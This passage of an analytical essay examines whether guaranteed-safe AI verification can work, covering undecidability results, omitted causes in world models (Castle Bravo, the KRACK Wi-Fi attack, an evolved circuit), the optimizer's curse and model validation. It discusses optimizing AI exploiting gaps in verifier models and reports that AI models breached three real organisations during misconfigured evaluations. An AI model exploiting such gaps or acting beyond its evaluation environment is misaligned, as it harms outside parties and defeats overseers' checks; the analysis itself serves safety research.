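It is weaker support for useful prediction. Many of the 240 rules are already simple, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could not say whether any of the complicated ones was irreducible except rule 110, which they count as irreducible because it is universal. Zwirn and Delahaye list rule 110 only as a candidate. The predictable coarse version of rule 110 is rule 0, under which every cell is 0 after one step. It comes from giving the block 01010 the value 1 and all other blocks the value 0, so it only restates that 01010 never comes back. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this behaviour "trivial", but *Prediction* (2010)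 more generously describes the coarse-grained rule 110 as "relatively simple and predictable".

Twelve of the 16 failures are rules 30, 45 and 106 and their equivalents, such as mirror images, all of which produce patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether limited computing power or something deeper caused the failures.

They also constructed a less trivial case by hand, in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110, and the digits follow rule 128. The whole system is as complicated as rule 110, but the digits are easy to predict without tracking the letters. The example is artificial, though engineers aim for something similar when they keep a safety mechanism separate from the complicated system it guards.

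### The invariants people need

A critic can accept all these proofs and reply that harm may depend on details that a coarse description omits. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that two states with the same coarse description can develop differently, and that the difference may grow without limit. The coarse rule remains correct because it ignores this difference, but the difference may still matter to people. For example, a model of an AI's internet traffic that records only the number of bytes could predict that number perfectly and still be useless for safety, because it cannot distinguish a recipe from instructions for a weapon.

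Invariants that are easy to prove may also not be the ones that safety requires. Rule 110 never spreads to the right, but this doesn't protect cells on the left. Nothing physical travels faster than light, but light covers a distance equal to the Earth's diameter in about 0.04 seconds, so this limit protects nobody from an AI connected to the internet. Tighter limits, such as the top speed of a vehicle or the capacity of a pipe, are more useful. They exist where somebody built the machinery or can measure it, but the corresponding limits for rumours, prices or scientific discoveries are much less clear.

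There is also no general method for finding invariants. Suppose a program could find a proof whenever the fourteen digits 01101001101000 never appear from a given starting row. If we ran it alongside the automaton, eventually either the digits would appear or the program would find a proof, which would settle whether the corresponding Turing machine halts. No algorithm can settle this for every machine, so no such program can exist. For any reliable proof system, there are also starting rows from which the digits never appear but the system cannot prove it. Some true safety statements are therefore unprovable in that system, even with more computing power.

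These points show that a guarantee may be unavailable for a particular property of a particular system, but not that guarantees are unavailable for every property worth having. Rule 110 has both provable and unprovable properties, so we can't tell from irreducibility alone whether a useful property is provable. Someone who thinks that no useful invariant exists for an AI that trades on financial markets, for example, has to argue from facts about markets.

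### Rice's theorem and the right to refuse

The unprovable cases matter most when a verifier has to judge any program it receives. Consider a program that keeps the tank's valve open while it runs a computation in the background, and permanently shuts the valve if that computation finishes. The tank is safe exactly if the computation never halts, so a verifier that could judge every such program correctly would solve Turing's halting problem.

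Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this to any property that concerns what a program computes, rather than how its code looks, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. The theorem excludes only a single algorithm that always gives the right answer for all programs. It does not identify any program that nobody can verify, although critics often cite it as proof that nobody can verify AI systems.

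A GS AI verifier doesn't have to judge every program correctly. It can approve an output only when it finds a proof that the output is safe in the world model, and refuse everything else. Such a verifier never approves anything unsafe in that model, but it may refuse too many harmless outputs.

The designer can also change the program. If the override from the previous example opens the valve whenever the level is above 90, the program with the background computation becomes safe whatever that computation does, even though it is still just as hard to tell whether the computation halts.

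In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw the same lesson from Rice's theorem. They propose building AIs from components already proven to have a desired property, using only operations that preserve it. This yields an infinite family of systems guaranteed to have that property. In one of their designs, a judge function checks each output of an arbitrary model that is guaranteed to halt, and a filter replaces any output that fails the check with a harmless one.

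Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. For anything that acts on the world, the judge also needs a world model, since whether "shut the valve" is acceptable depends on the water in the tank. They also warn that a guarantee about single outputs may no longer hold when the model runs in a loop, as AI agents do, and they recommend forcing every system to stop after a limited number of steps. That seems stricter than necessary, because the tank's controller has an invariant that holds however long it runs.

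### Two impossibility results from 2026

Two papers from 2026 claim more than Rice's theorem establishes. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all behaviour that complies with a policy. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no AI can be both fully general and verifiably safe over time. The implications of both claims depend largely on what their theorems quantify over.

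| Result | What it rules out | Does it affect a system designed for verification? |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan, main theorem | In any sound proof system, for every large enough n: a proof that some behaviour x complies *and* has complexity above n | No. The verifier has to prove only that x complies |
| Gumbau Mezquita on finite systems | One algorithm that decides, for every statement in a formal language, whether it holds in all finite structures | No. The designer needs a proof of one statement |
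| Gumbau Mezquita on self-modification | For a rule of self-modification that makes at least one safe program unsafe: one algorithm that decides, for every program, whether the next change alters its safety status | Not if the rule never makes a safe program unsafe |
| Gumbau Mezquita on limited observation | A verifier that judges by finitely many observed behaviours at each stage and that no changing system can fool | Only if it relies on tests instead of proofs about the code |

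Hasan uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string. He encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy as one string x. Suppose a proof system could prove, for arbitrarily large n, that a specific x complies and has complexity above n. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found one, and print that x. The program needs little more than the digits of n, so for large n it would be shorter than n, which contradicts the proof that x has complexity above n.

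The argument is valid, but it does not depend on compliance. The proof would still work if "x complies" were replaced with "x equals x". Gregory Chaitin's 1974 work had already shown that proof systems cannot establish high complexity. Hasan's theorem does not establish his conclusion that some highly complex behaviour complies even though no verifier can certify it.

Suppose a policy requires the valve to be open whenever the level is above 90, and coin flips determine a million readings of the level. Almost every possible record is extremely complex, because there are too few short programs to print them all. A checker can still confirm line by line that the controller complied every time, without determining how complex the record is.

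Hasan's remedy is for the AI to attach a proof to each output, which is close to what GS AI proposes. The remedy assumes that such proofs exist, even for complex outputs.

Gumbau Mezquita grants that one can, in principle, verify any single finite system by exhaustive search, although in the worst case the search is hopelessly long. He argues against Melo and colleagues that nobody can extend this to all finite systems, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can even list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. But particular statements of this kind can be easy to prove, such as the statement that every finite queue with at least one person in it has a last person.

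His result on self-modification is more interesting, since a guarantee that lapses when the AI rewrites itself would be worth little. He infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program already certified as safe will still be safe after its next change, and that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. A small example satisfies all his conditions and contradicts both claims:

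1. Call a program safe if it gives an answer to every input. He uses this property himself to illustrate the theorem.
2. Let each modification add 1 to all the program's answers, with one exception: if the program answers 0 to the input 0, its successor never answers anything.
3. This rule makes some safe programs unsafe, as the theorem requires.
4. Start with a program that always answers 1. Its successors always answer 2, then 3, then 4. It keeps changing for ever and remains safe for ever, and induction proves it.
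5. For any program already known to be safe, a single run on the input 0 shows whether the next change will spoil it.

The theorem is correct. The difficulty it describes comes from programs that nobody has shown to be currently safe, so the theorem does not affect a certificate that somebody already holds.

The result on limited observation is also correct. For any verifier that checks finitely many behaviours at each stage and approves whenever they are all acceptable, there is a changing system that behaves well exactly where the verifier checks and badly everywhere else. This is a serious problem for certification by testing. Gumbau Mezquita extends the result to every verifier that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that none can inspect infinitely many behaviours. But a verifier can also read the code, which may let it prove something about infinitely many behaviours without inspecting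 each one. For example, the proof about rule 110's edge uses two entries in the rule's table and covers infinitely many rows.

He also discusses ways to avoid the theorem on self-modification. A designer can allow only a small set of changes, or require the AI to prove that an action is safe before taking it. He agrees that the theorem may not apply in the first case, but the AI loses some capacity for self-improvement. In the second, it cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the verifier. How much ability an AI would lose depends on the system and the task, and none of these theorems quantifies the loss.

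## How do models come to leave out causes that nobody foresaw?

The override that opens the tank's valve above 90 units works with any AI, however unpredictable, but it can fail because of the builder's second pipe. That pipe adds 3 units an hour, so a half-full tank can overflow after 25 hours even though the proofs remain valid.

A different mistake could cause the same flood. Suppose there is only one pipe, but the engineer who wrote "at most 4" misread a gauge that showed 7. The model then includes a term for the inflow but has a wrong parameter. This differs from the case with the second pipe, where the model is missing a variable even though the number in it is right.

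Engineers can correct a wrong parameter by putting a better meter on the pipe, or they can vary the number to see when the proof fails. Here the proof holds for any limit up to 5, so they know how large an error they can tolerate. Neither method helps with a missing variable. A meter on the first pipe would provide more evidence for the limit of 4 every day, even while the tank filled from the second pipe.

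Formally, a missing variable is the same as a parameter set to zero. For example, "4 plus nothing from a second pipe" describes the same model as "4". But an engineer can only vary the numbers she has written down, and nobody writes down a zero for every pipe that might exist.

An omitted cause may also respond to the action that the verifier approved. Suppose the second pipe has a float switch that opens it permanently once the level drops to 45. With the valve open and 4 units an hour coming in, the tank exactly matches the model's predictions for five hours. Then the switch opens the pipe, and the tank overflows 27.5 hours later. Leaving the valve shut for a while would not have triggered the switch, so the action with the safety proof causes the overflow.

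A model may leave out a cause because scientists don't know about it or have judged it negligible. The people who write a proof may leave out a part of the system that is well understood. A search process may also find a cause that no designer had any reason to consider.

### Castle Bravo and the neglected isotope

In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb's fuel was a solid compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. The designers at Los Alamos counted on the lithium-6, which made up about 40% of the lithium. A neutron hitting lithium-6 produces tritium, which fuses with the heavy hydrogen and releases energy.

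The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to absorb a neutron and then decay over nearly a second. That is far too slow to matter in a nuclear explosion, so they treated it as inert.

The bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons). Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as 5 to 6 megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as 6 to 7. The most useful figure for judging guarantees is the range the designers thought possible, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive gives as 4 to 8 megatons. Like the limit of 4 on the tank's inflow, this range was supposed to allow for uncertainty, but the actual yield was almost double its upper end.

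Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Part of the damage came from a more ordinary error. The planners knew wind direction mattered and had checked it, but the wind veered east, towards inhabited atolls.

According to the usual explanation, a neutron with more than about 2.5 million electronvolts of energy can split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, and fusion produces neutrons with 14 million electronvolts. The supposedly inert isotope would then have supplied extra fuel and neutrons. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, cites Bravo as an example of incomplete modelling, following Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. It adds that a later test in the series, Castle Romeo, gave 11 megatons, triple the prediction, because of the same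 assumption that lithium-7 was inert.

That explanation is now in doubt. In 2024, scientists at Los Alamos repeated the calculation with modern codes and concluded that the lithium-7 reactions "did not contribute very significantly to the yield". They agree that their predecessors treated lithium-7 crudely, but not that this explains an error of more than a factor of two. If they are right, the error in the best-known example of an omitted cause may have come from a wrong parameter, or from omitting something else. No one disputes that the yield fell outside the stated range, but the reason is still unsettled after seventy years.

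### Proofs that stop at the edge of the system

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) how to read traffic that the key was meant to protect. Their attack, known as KRACK, works roughly like this:

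1. After the third message, the phone installs the key and starts sending encrypted data. It numbers the packets, and the number goes into the encryption so that no two packets are scrambled in the same way.
2. The attacker blocks the phone's fourth message. The access point assumes that something got lost and sends the third message again, as the Wi-Fi standard prescribes.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and starts numbering from the beginning.
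4. New packets are now scrambled in the same way as old ones. If the attacker can guess the content of one, she can work out the content of its counterpart.

The attacker never learns the key and never impersonates anyone, so everything He and colleagues proved is still true. Vanhoef and Piessens explain that the formal models did not cover when a device installs the key, and so did not rule out installing it twice.

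Finding this flaw required no scientific discovery. The published standard included resending lost messages, and cryptographers had long known that reusing packet numbers was dangerous. But the proof covered the exchange of messages, and the danger arose from how the phone installed the resulting key. One can also blame the specification, since the theorem concerned the secrecy of the key, while users care about the secrecy of their traffic. However, a specification that covered traffic would not have helped unless the model also included key installation.

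Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such gaps systematically in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers and come with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading code and running tests.

| Where the bugs were | Number |
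|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and other software | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

They found no bugs in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered. Such protocols are hard to get right, so this is a success for verification. The bugs they did find came from assumptions about what the proofs did not cover. For example, Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the system used an ordinary internet protocol that sometimes does, and a duplicate could make the stored data inconsistent.

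Fonseca and colleagues are encouraged that the faulty assumptions concerned only a small part of the unverified software, mostly where it met the verified part, because this tells testers where to look. That advantage depends on the system having few points of contact with the outside world. A database interacts with the world through a network connection and a disk, whose behaviour engineers have documented for decades, while an AI that hires people and signs contracts does so through everyone it deals with.

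### A circuit that used what the designers ignored

Engineers can often safely leave a cause out of a model because they never build anything that depends on it. Adrian Thompson's experiment at the University of Sussex, described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), shows how a search process can produce a design that does depend on such a cause.

Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. He used a chip with logic cells that software can rewire, and ran an evolutionary algorithm to find the wiring for a block of 100 cells. The algorithm started with 50 random configurations, loaded each into the real chip, and scored how well it separated the tones. It then bred the next generation from the better ones, with random changes. Thompson didn't provide a clock signal, which human designers would normally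 use to keep a digital circuit in step. After a few thousand generations, the circuit separated the tones almost perfectly.

Thompson then fixed cells at a constant value to see which ones mattered. Most did not, but five of those that did had no wired path to the output. He suggested that they acted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. When he loaded the same configuration into a different part of the same chip, it performed worse.

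Engineers usually model such a chip as a set of switches that influence one another only through their wires. In that model, the five cells are irrelevant. The model works for human designs because designers take care to stay within the conditions under which it is accurate. The algorithm instead kept whatever raised the score, including some physical effects that the model leaves out.

Nobody had proved anything about Thompson's circuit, so no guarantee failed. The circuit is evidence only that a search can produce a design that depends on an omitted cause without anyone intending it. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its AI models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. A model of those evaluations that included only the intended test environment would have left out the organisations.

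### Why choosing the best plan makes omissions worse

Suppose a verifier with a flawed world model approves 1,000 plans, 10 of which are dangerous because the model omits a cause. Someone who picks an approved plan at random has a 1 in 100 chance of picking a dangerous one. A planner instead picks the plan that looks most profitable. If danger is unrelated to apparent profit, the risk is still 1 in 100. But if the 10 dangerous plans are among the 20 that look most profitable, and each of those 20 is equally likely to rank first, the risk is 1 in 2, even though the model and the verifier have not changed.

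Danger and apparent profit often go together because precautions cost money, and a plan looks cheaper if it skips a precaution against a hazard that the model lacks. If a factory's world model has no river in it, pouring waste into the river appears to be free disposal. A planner that compares costs can choose this option without knowing about the river or intending any harm.

Even without such a link, choosing the best-looking plan favours plans that the model overrates. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse. If several plans have equal real value and a model misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed error, the best-looking of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by about 3.2. When a more capable planner compares more plans, its chosen plan therefore falls further short of its predicted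 value, unless the planner's model also improves.

Optimisation also uses up safety margins. An AI tasked with storing as much water as possible would look for the verifier-approved plan that keeps the tank fullest, perhaps one that holds the level just below 99. In the model this is as safe as holding it at 50. If the extra 3 units an hour then arrive, the level rises by 2 an hour even with the valve open, and the tank overflows in about half an hour, compared with 25 hours from a level of 50. The free space would have protected against a cause that nobody had thought of, but the proof gave the AI no reason to keep it.

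Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a similar effect in safety specifications. A measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary situations but stop matching it once an AI optimises against the stand-in, an example of Goodhart's law. They do not extend this warning to world models, but the same reasoning applies. It applies even if the AI only submits plans until the verifier accepts one, because repeated submission is also a search through the model's mistakes.

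Selecting among plans makes a model's existing errors more dangerous but does not create new ones. If the inflow really never exceeds 4, no planner can exploit that assumption, however many plans it compares. The argument therefore applies only to models that omit relevant causes, so it matters whether anyone could ever list them all.

### Can anyone list what matters in advance?

In *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*, Brian Beckage, Louis Gross and Stuart Kauffman (2011) give several reasons why ecosystems are hard to predict. Two of these are that it is difficult to say in advance which features of a species' niche will be relevant, and that ecosystems tend to create new niches.

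Kauffman's favourite example is the swim bladder, the gas-filled sac that many fish use to control their depth. Biologists think it evolved from the lungs of early fish. Once it existed, worms and bacteria could live in it. An observer who had measured everything about those early fish would have had no reason to include "suitability of the swim bladder for worms" among her variables, because there were no swim bladders yet. Each new organ or species brings relevant features that no earlier list of variables could have contained, and it can make further organs and species possible.

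Software offers a case closer to AI. In an online debate about formal verification, one participant asked how anybody could prove that a program will never send a series of normal requests that triggers an unknown bug in a server elsewhere on the internet. Programmers can prove a lot about how their own program behaves, but to prove that it harms nothing else, they would need a model of everything it might reach, including the bugs. The participant added that the problem is much worse for a piece of synthetic DNA, since every bit of a server's software can at least in principle be known.

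Both arguments are strong against models that describe the world by uses and roles, such as "habitat" or "harmless request", but weaker against models that describe it by physical quantities. The first swim bladder opened up new ways of living, but it obeyed conservation of energy and added no new kind of force. A bound on a pond's total energy would still have held after the worms arrived. Someone who wants a complete list of causes could therefore try to write it in terms of physics, which has few basic ingredients.

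### The dispute over the completeness of physics

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, holds that physicists already have this list. He was replying to Andrew Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience. The Standard Model describes the known particles and the forces between them other than gravity, which general relativity describes. Carroll's claim excludes black holes, the early universe and energies above about 100 billion electronvolts, whereas chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts.

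A commenter offered to bet, at high odds, that at least one common everyday experience depends on physics nobody yet understands. He argued that the evidence that known physics accounts for daily life is weaker than it looks. Nobody can compute what the Standard Model implies for turbulence or for most materials, so a conflict between the theory and daily life could go unnoticed. He recalled that the small errors of Newton's theory of gravity looked like measurement noise until relativity explained them. Physicists can show that a particular cause, such as gravity between molecules, is irrelevant to how water freezes, but he thinks they cannot rule out every cause that nobody has named.

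Another participant, who had worked on molecular simulation, defended Omohundro on the physics. A new force that affects large collections of atoms would almost certainly also disturb measurements on single atoms, which agree with theory to within parts per million or better. This seems the stronger argument, because it rules out most new forces without requiring anyone to compute turbulence. The comparison with Newton is also less damaging than it sounds, since his theory remains accurate enough for bridges and water tanks.

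But the same participant added that he probably agreed with the commenter about formal verification. Knowing all the laws of physics does not give anyone a complete model. By his rough estimate, physicists can calculate nuclei directly from the theory of quarks only up to about two protons and neutrons in total. Lithium-7 has seven, and physicists still rely on measurements to know how often a fast neutron splits it. A bomb designer who knew the final laws of nature could still have treated it as inert.

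Dalrymple and colleagues think physics is accurate enough for a guarantee if the specification also forbids moving the system into conditions where physical theories may fail. But they concede that people have to observe the initial conditions, as in their example of the toxic molecule, and they want a cautious allowance for uncertainty in what people infer from those observations.

For omitted causes, that concession matters more than the bet, because the tank would still overflow even if Omohundro won. The second pipe is made of ordinary atoms and carries ordinary water. We could use a complete physics to predict what the pipe will do if it is there, but not to find out whether it is there. The resent Wi-Fi message, the duplicate packet and the coupling between Thompson's cells all obeyed known laws too.

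### Repair after the event

A defender of guarantees can point out that people could repair these models once they knew the cause. Software makers changed Wi-Fi devices to stop resetting packet numbers when a message is repeated. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a proof for the corrected handshake, using a model detailed enough to include key reinstallation. Thompson later evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures at once, so that the circuits could not depend on the quirks of a single chip. On this view an omission is an ordinary mistake, and explicit models make it easier to find and correct.

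The history of engineering supports the defender. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Nobody proved that the list of things that can destroy a bridge was complete, but engineers learned the important ones, mostly from collapses, and there turned out to be few enough to learn.

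Bravo fits this account less well. The planners of the next large Pacific series, in 1956, limited its total yield to 20 megatons, a sensible precaution that did not require knowing what had gone wrong with Bravo. If the 2024 calculation is correct, the explanation that everyone accepted for decades was largely mistaken.

The other repairs also came after somebody had found the problem. Fortunately, researchers found KRACK and told manufacturers before publishing it, and Fonseca and colleagues were looking for bugs in research prototypes. The islanders downwind of Bikini had no such warning. If an AI's first serious failure could be irreversible, learning from failures comes too late unless smaller failures of the same kind happen first.

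Repairing a model also doesn't show how many causes are still missing. Finding 16 bugs, for example, doesn't rule out more. In 2021, a year after the new proof for the Wi-Fi handshake, Vanhoef disclosed another set of flaws in the Wi-Fi standard, some of which dated back to 1997. They concerned how devices split and combine data frames.

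## Can a model of the open world be validated?

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time. The station had detected its own radar signals reflected off the rising moon, a possibility the system's designers had not foreseen.

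Nobody had proved the station's program correct, but Smith (1985) concluded in *The Limits of Correctness* that such a proof would not have prevented the alarm. Programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the surroundings, and the model in this case omitted the moon.

Smith drew a diagram with the model between the computer and the world. Logicians have an exact theory of how programs relate to models, but he wrote that "we have no theory" of how models relate to the world. He wanted proofs of correctness to be called proofs of "relative consistency", because they only compare two formal descriptions. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom egdaylight quotes, made the same point about formal verification 35 years later.

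Simulation does not close this gap, because a simulator also runs on a model. If that model leaves out the moon, no number of simulated nights will produce the false alarm. In Smith's view, only actual use tests the link between model and world, and nobody could safely test a system for fighting a nuclear war that way.

Smith's conclusion, which Ladkin, a critic of the essay, calls drastic, is narrower than it may sound. Smith thought proofs were useful because writing one forces programmers to spell out their model. He also expected models to work better for warehouse stock or flight paths, where people have already defined the relevant objects, than for negotiations between people. He thought human judgement had the same problem, since people also reason with partial models. But the people assessing the Thule alarm had time to consider evidence that the system lacked, and Smith suggested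 slowing weapons systems down to give people that time.

### Certainty and good evidence

Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that a completely reliable proof of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process, and people learn how physical processes behave from experience, which is never conclusive.

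Many computer scientists were furious. A letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, protested that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. A year later, the logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* and reported that some of Fetzer's opponents had argued that his reasoning would also rule out physics. A physical logic gate does not always behave like the corresponding mathematical function, but it comes close enough for the mathematics to be useful.

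Barwise agreed with Fetzer that a theorem about a model is not a theorem about a machine. He thought many computer scientists confused the two, and called this confusion the Fallacy of Identification. But the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics, and they can still have good reasons to trust a model. For a computer those reasons are unusually strong, because people designed the machine and know how it works.

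Barwise was less confident about modelling the machine's surroundings. A proof that a program carries out an algorithm doesn't show that the algorithm is the right one for the task. Showing that also requires a model of the environment and the users, including their beliefs, desires and skill with a mouse. Compared with this, he wrote, modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake". His optimism about verifying programs therefore gives little support to GS AI, which needs a model of the surroundings.

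Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who thinks proofs make testing unnecessary. Engineers who work with proofs don't think so. Every function in seL4, an operating-system kernel, has been formally verified, but its developers still test the code that the proofs assume is correct, the configurations that no proof covers, its speed, and whether its interface does what they intended.

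By 1990 the two sides had moved closer. Fetzer (1990) contrasted an absolute guarantee with relative, inconclusive evidence, and treated the choice of methods as depending on how confident people need to be. This argument does not refute proponents of GS AI, who already accept that their guarantees are conditional on a model. But they still have to say how much confidence in the model is enough and where it could come from.

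### Confirmed but never verified

In the early 1990s, American officials used computer models to judge whether a repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste. The Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz replied that nobody can establish this for a natural system, because natural systems are never closed.

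"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" uses a promise to illustrate the problem: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds nobody at home, because the speaker's mother has died. The promise was sincere but did not list every circumstance that might matter. On another day the visitor finds the speaker at home working and concludes that it is raining. This doesn't follow, since she may have stayed in despite good weather. For the same reason, a correct prediction does not prove that the model behind it is true.

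More than one model can fit the same observations. Suppose the tank's engineers can measure only the water level. With the valve open, the level falls by 2 units an hour. They model this as 3 units flowing in and 5 draining out each hour, but the real figures are 5 and 7. The two errors cancel, so the model predicts every reading correctly while the valve stays open. If somebody shuts the valve when the tank is half full, it overflows after 10 hours instead of the nearly 17 the model predicts.

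A common safeguard is to fit a model to one part of the data and check it against the rest. But Oreskes and colleagues report that the model usually does poorly on this check and that modellers then adjust it, so the remaining data also become part of the fit. Even a model that passes may fail later. An error too small to notice over decades of measurements can grow large over the lifetime of a waste repository, and conditions may also change.

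Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can at most confirm a model. More numerous and varied successful predictions make it more probable that the model has no serious flaw, but never certain.

This conclusion applies to every general claim about nature, as they acknowledge. It covers the mechanics that engineers use for bridges as much as a model of groundwater, so it cannot by itself show that models of the open world are too poor to rely on. Part of the disagreement is about what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential and others called it impossible, while a third group thought that models could only be *in*validated. *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006), which is about physical events in general, calls validation the "major bottleneck". This implies that it is difficult but not hopeless.

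Proving that a model of the open world is true is impossible, but this is harmless because no engineer has ever had such a proof. Validation can also mean gathering enough evidence to act on, and whether that is possible depends on the model and on what the guarantee has to cover. The two explanations of the falling water level imply different flows, but both imply that the tank will not overflow with the valve open. Rival models are dangerous only when they fit the data but give different answers about safety, such as a model with a limit of 4 and one in which a storm brings 7 every ten years.

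### From Mars landers to AI

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* applies the argument to AI. The first limitation he describes is that nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, he expects proofs about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the lander's code would not cause its software to fail. Their proof did not cover the descent through the atmosphere or the effects of a transistor failure. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, so eliminating every software failure would reduce the failure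 rate only from about 50% to 40%.

The example shows that a proof about software covers a small part of a mission. It doesn't show that nobody could model the rest, because PropCheck's users never tried to. Dickson's better evidence is the self-driving car. Companies have had every incentive to prove that their cars drive safely and have spent heavily on the problem, but no car comes with a guarantee that it won't crash.

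Dickson adds four more limitations:

- Many of the worst threats are hard to model at all. Whoever wants to prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone would have to know where people will repost it and who will read it.
- A model also needs data about the present state of the world. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
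- AI may help to find proofs, but he sees less evidence that it will soon help to build the models. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on those.
- Even a correct proof about a machine's design does not show that the machine on the table was built to that design. Somebody has to inspect it, and the user of a chatbot on a distant server cannot.

The brain example assumes that a guarantee about people requires simulating them in detail. The proof for the tank did not require simulating water molecules, so this assumption needs an argument, and Dickson gives one only for particular threats. His point about inspection is more general and applies to the tank too, where work on the equations cannot replace inspecting the pipes. His conclusions also concern the near term, so they are forecasts of what people will manage to build, not proofs of impossibility in principle.

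Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to test software with randomly generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that proponents of GS AI haven't solved the problem of safety but "just moved it around a bit". They have to convince people that the world model matches the world, instead of showing that the AI is safe. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen.

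He also objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. But the size of the network matters less when the verifier checks only the AI's outputs. Finally, he argues that people who want AI to write verified software, instead of acting on its own, are relying on an unstable distinction. A user can ask such a tool for the best next action, carry it out automatically and ask again, which makes the tool an agent.

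Moving a problem can be progress if the new problem is easier. It is hard to tell whether an AI is safe with the valve by studying its neural network, but a plumber can check whether the pipe can deliver more than 4 units an hour. Hatfield-Dodds's argument is stronger when the new problem is as hard as the old one, as it would be for a model of how people react to everything a chatbot writes. In such a case, threat modelling may well be a better use of an expert's time.

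### How much can failure-free operation show?

Evidence for a world model could come from watching it succeed. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much evidence a perfect record provides, assuming that trials are independent and each has the same probability of failure.

1. The chance of N successes in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ.
2. If this chance is below 5%, a record of N successes is good evidence that the failure rate is lower than p.
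3. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If the tank's operator takes a reading every hour for a year and none of the 8,760 readings exceeds 4, the 95% upper bound on the rate of excessive inflow is 3/8,760 per hour, or three hours a year. A year of such readings is therefore weak evidence for the limit of 4, and weaker still if the hours of excessive inflow cluster in storms, because the readings are then not independent.

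For critical systems, regulators often want failure rates of around one in a billion hours. By the same rule, demonstrating such a rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

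Butler and Finelli also examined saving time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years.

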